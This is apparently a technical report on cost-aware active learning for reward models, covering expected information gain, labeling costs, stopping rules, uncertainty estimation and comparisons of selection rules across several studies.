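The fair-value calculation requires rewards and costs in the same units, but a developer who has only a budget has no rate for converting between them. Xie and colleagues show that, for independent boxes and a limit on average spending, the best policy multiplies every cost by a constant λ and then applies the same rule. This constant acts as the exchange rate between money and reward, and it is larger when the budget is tighter.

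Bıyık, Palan and colleagues use such an exchange rate directly. Their robot chooses the question x with the highest value of

EIG(x) − c(x),

where c(x) is the question's cost expressed in bits, and it stops when the highest value is negative. Their theorem states that stopping is optimal if and only if this value is negative. If it is at least zero, another question doesn't lower the expected total, so stopping can't be the only sensible choice. If it is negative, suppose the robot asks k more questions anyway. Because returns diminish, they provide no more information together than the sum of their separate gains today. Each of those gains is smaller than the question's cost, so the total must be a loss.

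The proof requires known costs, a correct model of how people answer, and answers that are independent given the person's values. It adds up the gains from a fixed list of questions, so it doesn't cover a robot that decides after each answer whether to ask another.

The split pair gives a counterexample. If each label costs the equivalent of 0.22 bits, the rule is to stop after the first, because a second is worth only 0.21 bits. But the second label has an 18% chance of contradicting the first, which would raise the value of a third to 0.53 bits. Buying the second label, and a third only if the first two disagree, would provide an average of 0.31 bits at an average cost of 0.26. A developer who reacts to answers can therefore lose by following the theorem's rule when it means stopping, but not when it means continuing.

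Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule with simulated people on four tasks: a simple mathematical system, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm. They gave each question a non-monetary cost, made up of a constant plus an amount that was lower when the question's two options differed mainly in one respect. They used 100 simulated people to choose a constant that would make the rule stop at about the point where learning levelled off, then tested it on another 100.

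On all four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. Bıyık and colleagues later reported the same result with an equal cost for every question. The conditions of both tests favoured the rule, because the simulated people's answers matched the assumptions in the robot's model and success was measured by the same quantity the rule is designed to maximise. The tests don't show whether a developer paying real bills would stop at the right time.

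In a separate study with real people, which didn't test stopping, participants found questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by an older method that ignores label noise. If easier questions also take less time, a developer who pays by the hour and ranks labels by information gain alone will already favour cheap ones, so dividing by cost will change the ranking less.

### The price of a bit

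A developer has to decide how many dollars a bit is worth before subtracting a price from a gain in bits. In the $10 example, if a bit is worth $20, the label is worth $3 more than it costs and the review is worth $8 more, so the developer buys the review. If a bit is worth $8, the label is worth 60 cents more than it costs but the review is worth $2.80 less, so the developer buys the label and keeps the remaining $9.

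A price per bit that doesn't fit the budget can lead to bad purchases. Suppose the developer still has $10 but can now buy ten of the $1 labels, all on different questions. At $20 a bit, subtracting cost still ranks the review first, so the developer gets 0.9 bits from the review instead of 2 bits from the labels. A price just above $5 a bit would have ruled out the review and left the $10 for the labels.

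With many small labels that don't overlap, subtraction and division can select the same labels, because EIG − λc is positive exactly when EIG/c is greater than λ. If a developer using the ratio rule runs out of money when the best remaining label offers 0.1 bits per dollar, a developer using subtraction with a price of $10 per bit would buy the same labels. But that price is hard to know in advance, because bits aren't sold separately and the same number of bits may improve the trained model a great deal early in a project and hardly at all later.

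Division avoids this problem, since doubling every price or counting costs in cents leaves the ranking unchanged. However, the ratio alone gives a developer no reason to stop before the budget runs out, even if the best remaining label provides a thousandth of a bit per dollar. The developer can also set a minimum ratio, based on what else the money could buy. At $5 a bit, the minimum is 0.2 bits per dollar. If labels on the split pair cost $1 each, the developer would buy two, and a third only if the first two disagreed.

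## Estimating information gain and cost in practice

So far, this report has treated each label's information gain and cost as known. In practice, a developer has to estimate both for every candidate before buying a label, and an error in either estimate can change the ranking.

### One round of buying

For a reward model, one round goes as follows:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt and form pairs from them.
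2. Score both responses with every member of an ensemble, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each member's scores into a probability that annotators will choose response A.
3. Average these probabilities and calculate the entropy of the average. This is the predictive entropy.
4. Calculate the entropy of each member's own probability and average the results. This is the label noise.
5. Subtract the noise from the predictive entropy to get the expected information gain (EIG).
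6. Predict what the label will cost and divide the EIG by it.
7. Choose a batch, allowing for overlap between pairs, and send it to annotators.
8. Add the labels to the training set, retrain the ensemble and start again.

The table applies steps 2 to 6 to four invented pairs, using an ensemble of four members.

| Pair | Members' predictions that A wins | Predictive entropy | EIG | Cost | EIG per dollar |
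|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poems | 55%, 50%, 50%, 45% | 1.00 | 0.004 | $1.00 | 0.004 |
| Two legal answers | 95%, 90%, 20%, 15% | 0.99 | 0.47 | $10.00 | 0.05 |
| Two programs | 95%, 80%, 60%, 25% | 0.93 | 0.24 | $2.00 | 0.12 |
| Two short factual answers | 95%, 90%, 75%, 60% | 0.72 | 0.09 | $0.50 | 0.18 |

For the programs, the average prediction is 65%, which has an entropy of 0.93 bits. The members' own predictions have entropies of 0.29, 0.72, 0.97 and 0.81 bits, or 0.70 on average. The difference is 0.24 bits, and dividing by $2 gives 0.12 bits per dollar.

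Uncertainty sampling would start with the poems, from which the model would learn almost nothing. EIG alone puts the legal answers first. EIG per dollar puts the factual answers first and the poems last, which here is the exact reverse of ranking by predictive entropy. Labeling the factual answers and the programs provides about 0.3 bits for $2.50, while labeling the legal answers provides 0.47 bits for $10.

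The candidates generated in step 1 limit what the later steps can find. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 open-weight models and used a large language model as the annotator. One of the rules it tested picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. This rule chose a disproportionate number of answers from small, older models, because the quality of those answers varied most. Learning to score such answers is of little use to a developer whose finished model will never write them.

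### Getting several opinions from one large model

Training several complete reward models for an ensemble is rarely affordable, because it means fine-tuning billions of parameters several times per round. In most methods, the ensemble members share one language model, called the backbone, which converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers called features. The members differ only in the head, a small network on top of the backbone. Melo and colleagues keep the backbone frozen, so they can run it over the whole pool once, store the features and train heads of a few million parameters each on them.

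*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an epistemic neural network, which has an extra input that selects one of its versions. Each of the 100 versions adds the outputs of two heads, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained. Where the labels determine a response's value, the trained head learns to compensate for the random one. Elsewhere the random differences remain, so the versions give different estimates. Together, the extra heads add less than 5% to the size of a nine-billion-parameter model.

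Heads trained on the same labels can also converge on the same answer when the labels don't justify it, which would make the EIG too low. To counter this, Melikidze and colleagues penalise each head for moving away from its random starting weights, and weaken the penalty as labels accumulate. A second penalty keeps scores centred on zero. Without it, one head might score two responses 3 and 1 while another scores them 13 and 11. Both heads predict that the first response wins 88% of the time, but their scores for each response differ by 10 points, which greatly exaggerates their disagreement.

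The offset cancels out if the developer calculates EIG from choice probabilities, as in the procedure above. It causes problems for methods that estimate uncertainty about each response separately and then combine the two estimates, as Melikidze and colleagues do. Even with centred scores, such methods can overstate the uncertainty about a pair, because members that disagree about how good both responses are may still agree about how much better one is than the other.

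A different approach keeps a single head and calculates how precisely the labels have pinned down its weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, do this with Fisher information, a standard measure in statistics of how much data reveal about a parameter. If the head is linear and φ is the difference between the two responses' features, the information from all labels so far is the matrix

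J = Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that A wins. A pair contributes a lot if its responses have very different features and the outcome is in doubt. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

The inverse of J approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights. For a new pair, v = φᵀJ⁻¹φ is the variance of the estimated score gap, and the EIG is roughly ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)v), the formula from the Stanford slides. This formula assumes that beliefs about the weights follow a narrow bell curve, so it can distort a ranking by information gain per dollar when uncertainty is large. With p = 50% and v = 16, for example, it gives 1.16 bits, although a choice between two responses can provide at most 1 bit.

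*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) fits a similar bell curve, known as a Laplace approximation, to a head of about 512 parameters. The matrix for that head has about 262,000 entries. The matrix for all the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model would have about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the method applies the approximation only to the last layer.

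Dropout takes even less compute. The developer switches off a random selection of the network's units, records the prediction, repeats this with other selections, and treats the results as an ensemble. The spread of the predictions depends partly on how many units the developer switches off, and it may not shrink as labels accumulate. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites earlier evidence that dropout represents uncertainty poorly.

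Zhou and Biyik's own method assumes that most useful changes to a network lie along a few directions. They train the network briefly on a small warm-up set and extract the main directions in which its weights move. They then keep a bell curve over positions along those directions and update it after each new answer with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The update doesn't require retraining on earlier answers, and the developer can draw as many sample models from the curve as the EIG calculation needs. Zhou and Biyik tested this on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

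Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, compared four of these options: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble with small trainable additions throughout the backbone, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. They scored each method by how often its confident predictions were right. No method was best in every setting, and the choice and size of the backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when that backbone was already a trained reward model rather than a general language model. The linear head did best in most settings, although Yang and colleagues had left p(1 − p) out of J to make updates faster. Without that factor, a comparison with a 99% favourite counts as heavily as an even one, while the full formula gives it a twenty-fifth of the weight. *RewardUQ* did not test whether the methods selected more informative labels.

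When the heads of an ensemble share a frozen backbone, none of them can learn a distinction that the backbone's features leave out, so they all miss the same distinctions.

### A shortcut based on variance

When the members' predictions are close together, a developer can estimate EIG from their variance. Let p be the average prediction and p + δ one member's prediction. Approximating the entropy curve near p by a parabola gives

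H(p + δ) ≈ H(p) + H′(p)δ − δ² / (2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)).

EIG is H(p) minus the average of the left-hand side over all members. The middle term averages to zero because the deviations do, and the average of δ² is the variance, so

EIG ≈ Var(p) / (2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)) bits.

Here Var(p) is the variance of the members' predictions. For the split pair, with half the members at 90% and half at 10%, the variance is 0.16 and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the shortcut gives 0.46 bits, compared with the exact value of 0.53. The shortcut is closer for the programs (0.22 bits, exact value 0.24) and the factual answers (0.085 bits, exact value 0.088), where the members disagree less. If half the members are at 99% and half at 1%, it gives 0.69 bits instead of 0.92.

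Asghari and colleagues select by variance alone. For each prompt, they sample 16 responses, which makes 120 possible pairs, and pick the pair whose choice probability varies most across the 100 versions, as measured by variance. Leaving out p(1 − p) favours pairs near 50%. Suppose half the versions predict 60% for one pair and the other half predict 40%, while for a second pair half predict 99% and the other half 91%. The first pair's variance is about six times as high, but the EIGs are almost equal, at 0.029 and 0.028 bits.

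Small ensembles give imprecise estimates of the variance in their members' predictions. If those predictions are normally distributed, a variance estimate from four members is typically off by about 80%, and one from 100 members by about 14%.

### Overlap within a batch

Annotation vendors deliver labels in batches, so a developer has to choose many pairs before seeing any labels. If the highest-scoring pairs all address the same question, most of the batch is wasted.

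The members' predictions can reveal the overlap. Suppose a four-member ensemble predicts 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% on one pair and makes the same predictions on a second. Each label alone provides 0.53 bits, but the two together provide only 0.74, because both distinguish the same two members from the other two. If the predictions on the second pair are instead 90%, 10%, 90% and 10%, the two labels split the members differently and together provide the full 1.06 bits.

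The exact calculation for a batch takes the joint entropy of all its answers and subtracts the label noise of each pair. A batch of 64 pairs has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of answers, or about 18 billion billion, which is too many to list. Estimating the joint entropy from samples is possible but still takes a lot of computation. Melo and colleagues consider even approximations that add one pair at a time impractical for preference models at this scale.

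The joint calculation is much easier with Fisher information. Shen and colleagues' past-aware rule selects the batch that maximises the determinant of J after the batch's contributions are added to those of past labels. Statisticians call this the D-optimal criterion. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the information gain of the whole batch is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the determinant grows.

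Suppose the head has two weights, J starts as the identity matrix, and every pair has p = 50%. Two pairs have φ = (2, 0) and a third has φ = (0, 1.8). Each of the first two provides 0.50 bits on its own and the third provides 0.43, so a rule that scores pairs separately would select the two identical ones. But those two together provide 0.79 bits, less than the 0.93 bits from one of them and the third pair.

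Searching all possible batches would take too long, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They imagine labelling the entire pool, calculate how much the determinant would fall if they slightly reduced the weight of each pair in turn, and choose the pairs with the largest effect. A pair with many near-copies in the pool has a small effect, because the copies provide almost the same information. But exact copies always have the same effect, so this method tends to select all of them or none.

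Melo and colleagues handle overlap by adding a diversity term to the EIG:

score = EIG + β × diversity of the prompts bought so far, including this one.

The algorithm measures diversity from the backbone's features for each prompt. A prompt scores highly if its neighbours in the pool are far away and the developer has bought few of them. The algorithm updates this term after each pick, which only requires counting neighbours, and recalculates the EIGs after retraining. The developer has to choose the term's weight, β, because distance between prompts isn't measured in bits. Dividing the combined score by cost therefore no longer gives information per dollar, and a large β could lead the developer to buy obscure prompts simply because they are unlike the others.

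The simplest protection against near-copies is to buy only one pair per prompt, as Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues do. Both teams process every prompt in turn instead of searching for the most informative ones, so near-copies appear in a batch only as often as they do in the prompt set. However, they pay for a label on every prompt, including those on which the model has nothing left to learn.

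### Predicting the cost

None of the selection rules described in this section has a cost term. A developer who wants one can build it from payment and timing records:

cost per usable label = n × (w × t + f) / q,

where n is the number of judgements per pair, w the annotator's pay per minute, t the predicted minutes per judgement, f the platform's fee per judgement, and q the chance that the label survives quality checks.

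Suppose annotators earn $15 an hour and read 240 words a minute. Two 300-word responses take 2.5 minutes to read, and an easy decision takes another 30 seconds, so a judgement costs 75 cents, or 90 with a 20% platform fee. If the developer buys three judgements per pair and keeps 90% of such pairs, each usable label costs $3. For pairs of the same length on which people disagree, if the decision takes two minutes and the developer discards 40% of them because the judgements conflict, each usable label costs $6.75. A cost prediction based on length alone would be the same for both kinds of pair, and it would tend to be too low for the pairs that uncertainty sampling ranks highest.

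A developer can predict the time t with a regression on past judgements, using the length of the responses, the predicted gap in their scores, the topic and the annotator as inputs. Recorded times usually include some very long ones, such as when an annotator takes a break with the task open, so it makes sense to predict the logarithm of the time. Converting this prediction back to minutes gives the median time, but a developer who pays by the hour needs the mean to estimate the cost. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8 around its prediction, the mean is 38% higher than the median. A developer who uses the median will therefore underestimate the cost of pairs with unpredictable times.

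If a vendor charges a flat fee per pair, predicted time doesn't affect the buyer's bill, and only the chance of discarding a label makes some pairs more expensive than others. But a vendor that keeps receiving long and difficult pairs will probably ask for a higher fee in the next contract.

**Selection compute.** The cost of generating and scoring candidates affects how many a developer should consider, but not which ones to buy. Suppose scoring a candidate costs a tenth of a cent, and EIGs in the pool follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05 bits, so many pairs are close to zero and a few are much higher. For each label, the developer scores a fresh set of candidates and buys the best.

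| Price of a label | Best number of candidates to score | Bits per dollar with selection | Bits per dollar at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | about 200 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| $0.01 | 6 | 7.7 | 5 |
| $0.001 | none | at most 25 | 50 |

Selecting which items to label yields five times as much information per dollar as labeling without selection when each label costs a dollar, but half as much when each label costs a tenth of a cent. These figures assume that the scores used for selection are accurate.

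Generating responses can cost more than scoring them. Melikidze and colleagues generated all 30 responses to each prompt and had the AI judge rate every one, so that they could simulate many selection rules on the same data. Generating and judging used roughly equal amounts of computing. In real use, the judge would rate only the two selected responses, but the rule would still need all 30 to choose from. Picking two models at random would require generating and judging only two responses. If every response takes about the same amount of computing, selection therefore uses about eight times as much per label, before counting the ensemble. With an AI judge, selection would have to cut the number of labels more than eightfold to save any computing. If human labels cost a dollar or more each, the extra computing may matter much less. Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing which models to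 query before generating anything, which would reduce this extra computing.

### Why the worst estimates rise to the top

Ranking pairs by estimated information gain favors pairs whose gain is overestimated as well as pairs that are truly valuable. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 pairs, each truly worth 0.02 bits. If an ensemble of four models estimates the gains, chance differences between the models will make the top-ranked pair's estimate more than five times its true value. With 100 models, the estimate will be about one and a half times the true value. In both cases, the developer pays for the ranking but gets the same information as from labeling pairs chosen at random.

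Dividing by cost adds another source of error. Suppose the pool contains two kinds of pair, all costing $1:

- familiar pairs, which are worth 0.2 bits and which the developer estimates correctly;
- unfamiliar pairs, which are worth 0.1 bits, but for which the estimates of gain and cost are each equally likely to be twice or half the true value.

The developer overestimates the gain and underestimates the cost for a quarter of the unfamiliar pairs. These pairs appear to offer 0.2 bits for 50 cents, or 0.4 bits per dollar, so they rank above all the familiar pairs. The developer buys them first and gets half as much information per dollar as the familiar pairs would have provided.

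Underestimating a label's cost distorts its ratio of EIG to cost more than overestimating it by the same amount. If a label costs 50 cents, an estimate 40 cents too low raises the ratio fivefold, while an estimate 40 cents too high lowers it by less than half. An EIG calculated from the members' choice probabilities can't exceed 1 bit, but the ratio grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches zero.

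A minimum predicted cost, such as the platform's lowest fee, prevents the worst cases. Developers can also pull estimates towards the average. If errors account for half the variance in the estimated gains, and the average gain is 0.1 bits, then an estimate of 0.3 bits should be cut to about 0.2. The correction should be stronger for kinds of pair with less reliable estimates, which moves unfamiliar pairs down the ranking. When a cost is uncertain, developers should divide the gain by the expected cost instead of averaging the possible ratios. If a 0.1-bit label is equally likely to cost $0.50 or $2, its expected cost is $1.25, and many such labels would provide 0.08 bits per dollar. Averaging the two ratios would overstate this as 0.125.

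A developer who buys a pair because its predicted cost was too low learns the actual cost from the bill, which improves the next prediction. But a developer who skips a pair because its predicted cost was too high, or its predicted gain too low, never discovers the error.

### The first batch

Before any labels arrive, the heads of an ensemble disagree because of their random starting weights. This disagreement is still somewhat useful if the backbone already encodes the meaning of text. Asghari and colleagues give examples of pairs their network selected before training on any choices. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random heads give similar scores to responses with similar features, so at this stage the rule mostly finds responses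 that differ in meaning. It can't yet account for which differences annotators care about.

A developer can instead buy labels for a random first batch, as Hakimi and colleagues did with 30 comments, or begin from an existing reward model. Melikidze and colleagues did the latter, using a backbone that the Skywork project had trained on around 26 million preference pairs. The backbone provides useful features from the first round, but all the heads inherit any biases from its earlier training. Savings are also harder to interpret, because the count of new labels excludes those used to train the backbone.

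### Checking the estimates

The usual calibration check groups pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often annotators chose A. If the average prediction for 200 pairs is 80% and annotators choose A on 150 of them, the gap is 5 points, less than twice the standard error of 2.8 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by group size. Yang and colleagues report errors below 0.1 for all four methods they tested.

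This check doesn't measure EIG, because the tied pair and the split pair both have an average prediction of 50%. Yang and colleagues also test whether the true rate falls between the upper and lower limits each method predicts, but very wide limits always pass this test.

Having two annotators label the same pairs is a more direct check on label noise. A prediction by one ensemble member that A wins with probability p implies that two independent annotators will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over members, this is 82% for the split pair and 50% for the tied pair. The developer can buy second judgements on a few hundred pairs and compare actual with predicted agreement. Suppose every member predicts 50% for each pair of legal answers, so EIG is zero, but annotators agree on 85% of the pairs. Annotators who agree that often each choose the more common answer about 92% of the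 time, so the noise is only about 0.41 bits. Up to 0.59 bits per label remain to be learned, which the EIG estimate missed because all the members share the same error.

The pairs for these checks should come from a random sample of the pool, because the pairs a selection rule picks are not representative. A developer can set aside part of the budget for randomly chosen pairs and keep them out of training. At $1.30 per label, 500 labels cost $650 and measure an accuracy of around 75% to within about 4 points. They also show how long annotators take on pairs the rule would have rejected as too expensive, which is the only way to find out whether those pairs were in fact too expensive.

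To test the whole procedure, the developer can spend the same amount on a selected batch and a random batch, train a separate copy of the reward model on each, and compare the copies on the held-out labels. The cost of the selected batch should include the compute used to generate and score its candidates. If the copy trained on the random batch does as well, the estimates are not yet worth paying for.

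## Evidence from reward models

If a selection rule beats uncertainty sampling, that shows that subtracting label noise helps, and if it beats random selection, that shows that choosing which items to label is worth the effort. A rule can beat one baseline but not the other, so the two comparisons should be judged separately.

In the first two studies, both from 2024, Melo and colleagues replayed people's judgements of summaries, and *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated annotator to compare a chatbot's answers. Later, Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on chatbot prompts, and Zhou and Biyik trained reward models for simulated robots. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025), also later work, ranked abstract items that stand for responses.

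| Study | What the labels compare | What learns from them | Who labelled | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | summaries of Reddit posts | small heads on a frozen language model with 7 to 140 billion parameters | people (stored labels) | about 24,000, in batches of 320 |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | answers to requests for help | ten small heads on Gemini Nano | a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro | up to about 40,000, in batches of 32 |
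| Shen and colleagues | answers to helpfulness and harmlessness prompts | a small network on features from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B | an existing reward model | batches of 125 to 1,000 |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | 100 items with hidden scores and no text | one estimated score per item | a formula | 500 to 20,000 |
| Zhou and Biyik | clips of simulated robots and mazes | a network with two layers of 64 units | a formula using the true reward | 68, all but the first 8 one at a time |

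None of the five gives labels different prices, so every saving in this section is in labels, not dollars.

### Against uncertainty sampling

Of these studies, only Melo and colleagues' compares expected information gain (EIG) with predictive entropy on human labels. Their rule adds a diversity term to EIG, and they also tested a version that replaces EIG with predictive entropy. They compared the two versions by average log-likelihood, which is higher when the reward model gives more probability to the choices annotators made. The EIG version did much better on both Reddit posts and a separate set of news articles. Theory predicts this result when annotators agree only 60% to 75% of the time, because most of the predictive entropy is then noise.

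Diversity may explain part of that gap. The diversity term has a fixed weight, β, and on data this noisy, predictive entropies are much larger than information gains. Unless the researchers re-tuned β for the second version, switching to predictive entropy probably also made diversity count for less.

Shen and colleagues' Fisher-information score multiplies p(1 − p) by a factor that grows with the squared distance between the two responses' features. They also tested rules that use only one of these factors, which separates their effects more cleanly. Three invented pairs show how the rules differ, ignoring any overlap between pairs.

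| Pair | Chance that A wins | Distance between features | p(1 − p) | Distance squared | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near-copies of one answer | 50% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| a good answer and gibberish | 99% | 4 | 0.01 | 16 | 0.16 |
| two different, reasonable answers | 70% | 2 | 0.21 | 4 | 0.84 |

Entropy sampling picks the near-copies, a rule based on distance alone picks the gibberish, and the Fisher-information rule picks the two reasonable answers. Shen and colleagues measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a test prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was. The Fisher-information rule did best on both measures, outperforming either of its factors alone on both sets of prompts and with all three language models. Its results also varied less over five repeat runs. Shen and colleagues present learning curves but no overall figure for labels saved.

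The same experiment included BatchBALD, which extends BALD to whole batches and accounts for overlap in the information their items provide. It also performed worse than the Fisher-information rule, although both are designed to maximize information about the parameters. Shen and colleagues suggest that their rule is more robust because it represents uncertainty only about the network's last layer, whereas BatchBALD requires assumptions about all the layers. If they are right, how accurately a rule estimates information matters as much as the choice to measure it.

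Zhou and Biyik found a similar ranking on 12 control tasks from D4RL, a standard benchmark. EIG was the best selection rule overall, followed by disagreement between sampled models and then predictive entropy. They combined each rule with five ways of representing uncertainty and report that EIG was the only rule that did about as well as choosing questions at random, or better, with all five.

Despite its name, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's method, Swiss InfoGain, is a form of uncertainty sampling. They start from the definition of information gain and replace it with the entropy of the outcome, which drops the adjustment for label noise. They then simplify the entropy to p(1 − p). Both quantities peak at 50% and fall symmetrically on either side, so they rank any set of pairs identically. The study therefore compares uncertainty sampling with random selection, and doesn't test whether information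 gain is a better measure than uncertainty.

### Against random selection

Melo and colleagues' rule, with its diversity term, needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles. All the training labels came from Reddit, so the 68% figure reflects how well the reward model generalized to another kind of text. The reduction on Reddit posts was 31% to 33% across the three language model sizes. With about 24,000 labels, the reward model did as well as one trained on the whole pool of 92,858.

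Those counts leave out 33,083 labelled pairs that the researchers used to decide when to stop training and to tune the rule. They used the same pairs to decide when to stop training with random selection, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a developer starting without labels would also have to buy some for this purpose.

Without the diversity term, the rule is BALD. On Reddit posts, BALD did no better than random selection at any language model size, but it beat random selection on news articles.

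Shen and colleagues' Fisher-information rule also beat random selection. Zhou and Biyik compared the area under each run's learning curve, which measures how quickly log-likelihood rose. On the control tasks, the advantage over random questions depended heavily on how the reward model represented uncertainty.

| How the reward model represents uncertainty | EIG minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
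| ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| bell curve over all the weights | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| sampling the last layer's weights | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's subspace filter | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions barely improved the filter's score, but with EIG the filter still scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. The filter with random questions was therefore about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. On these tasks, improving how the model learned from 68 labels helped more than improving how they were chosen. However, when Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train robot controllers, all the methods with chosen questions led to similar performance.

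In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulation, uncertainty sampling easily beat random selection on the correlation between items' estimated and true scores, averaged over 100 runs. Random selection needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain, which stopped at around 2,500. Their figure of 86% greater data efficiency comes from this difference.

Part of that gap may come from how the two methods turn comparisons into scores. Swiss InfoGain updates chess-style Elo ratings after each round, while the baseline fits a Bradley-Terry model with only 20 steps of gradient descent. But random pairs scored with Elo ratings did worse than the baseline at around 550 comparisons, so the choice of pairs matters.

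The simulation also suits uncertainty sampling unusually well. If every item has had about the same number of comparisons, the gap between any two scores is about equally uncertain, so the pairs with predicted win probabilities nearest 50% also have the highest EIG. The simulation has no equivalent of two nearly identical answers. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, whereas every item in the simulation is compared. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge this limit and present their method as a way to assemble training data, not as a replacement for active learning.

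### Redundant pairs in a batch

Melo and colleagues attribute plain BALD's failure to repeated prompts. Their pool has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with an average of six to seven pairs for each. In a typical batch of 320 pairs chosen by BALD, about 70% of the prompts were distinct, so roughly 96 were repeats. A random batch would contain about three repeats if the pairs were spread evenly over the prompts. In its first batch, BALD sometimes selected the same prompt more than ten times.

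The diversity term removed repeats within batches for almost all of training. Both terms contributed to the gain, since removing either one made the rule do worse. Early on, diversity had the most influence on which pair came first in a batch, and EIG became the main influence as the unfamiliar prompts ran out. Adding the diversity term also improved two other selection rules that had no protection against repeats, one of them based on dropout.

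The number of labels the rule needs depends substantially on how it measures diversity. In a test by Melo and colleagues on Reddit posts, estimating diversity from the whole pool of prompts required about 20% fewer labels than estimating it from the purchased prompts alone. If that difference holds at the accuracy where they measured the 33% saving, using only the purchased prompts would have saved only about 16% compared with random selection.

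Zhou and Biyik's results fit this explanation. They used EIG without a diversity term, but after the initial 8 labels they bought labels one at a time and updated the model after each, so a second question on the same point would have scored lower. The Fisher-information score that Shen and colleagues used accounts for overlap by itself. They tested a version that considers only the overlap within a batch and another that also considers past labels, and both did well. Past labels may have mattered little because each round drew 500 prompts at random from 40,000.

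The Fisher-information rule did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Retraining took only a few minutes with 10,000 labels, but getting labels back often enough is difficult. At one round a week, Melo and colleagues' 75 rounds would take almost a year and a half. If a developer spent all of Lambert's typical $500,000 contract on $10 comparisons, each of the six weekly batches would contain about 8,000 pairs, eight times the largest batch that Shen and colleagues tested. Their rule still performed best at the largest size they tested, but its advantage might not survive in much larger batches.

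### Better candidate pairs

A rule can also gain by choosing from better candidates. For each prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues generated up to 100 responses with Gemini Nano, and the rules differed in which two went to the annotator:

- Passive sampling takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann sampling favours responses that the current reward model scores highly, and uses no estimate of uncertainty.
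- Infomax takes the pair whose choice probability varies most across the ensemble, a close relative of EIG.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes its favourite response, then does the same with another draw until it has two different responses.

In the test, each reward model picked the best of 100 new responses to each prompt. Its win rate was how often the simulated annotator would prefer those picks to ordinary Gemini Nano responses. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which was the best rule overall. Passive sampling needed 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

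Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax selects pairs for the information they provide, whether or not it helps to find the best response. If earlier labels have shown that two responses are both poor, infomax may still select them for comparison. The resulting label would give information about the parameters but probably wouldn't change a decision. Double Thompson sampling would rarely select such a pair, because each response it selects must be the one that some ensemble member scores highest. None of the four rules ranks pairs by predictive entropy, so the experiment doesn't compare information gain with uncertainty sampling.

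The tenfold saving over passive sampling has more than one cause. Boltzmann sampling was the best of the rules that don't use uncertainty estimates, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from comparing good responses. Passive sampling was also at a disadvantage because each reward model trained only on its most recent 3,200 labels. By 30,000 labels, almost nine tenths were no longer used for training, and they affected the model only through the weights carried over between rounds. A developer who had paid for 30,000 labels would train on all of them, and the saving would probably be smaller.

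Later work has weakened the case against seeking information for its own sake. Shen and colleagues' rule also aims to learn the parameters in general, yet it beat the other rules they tested when they judged each reward model by the response it picked as best out of 500. They didn't test Thompson sampling, which might have done better. Asghari and colleagues returned to choosing pairs by variance for their 2026 system, as the previous section describes. Infomax's weakness may therefore depend on which responses are available, because a rule can waste fewer labels on poor responses if the candidates include few of them.

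Shen and colleagues changed the candidate pairs in a different way, by allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts. With 500 prompts and 10 responses to each, there are 22,500 pairs that share a prompt and millions that don't. They limited the candidates to a random 20,000 of the cross-prompt pairs, so the number of candidates hardly changed. Reward models learned more efficiently with every selection rule, and entropy sampling improved most.

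The two-factor score probably explains that. Among responses to one prompt, a near tie is often a pair of similar answers, and labeling it yields little information. Two responses to different prompts usually have very different features even when their scores are close. Entropy sampling ignores feature differences, but comparing responses across prompts can partly make up for this. The Fisher-information rule still performed better.

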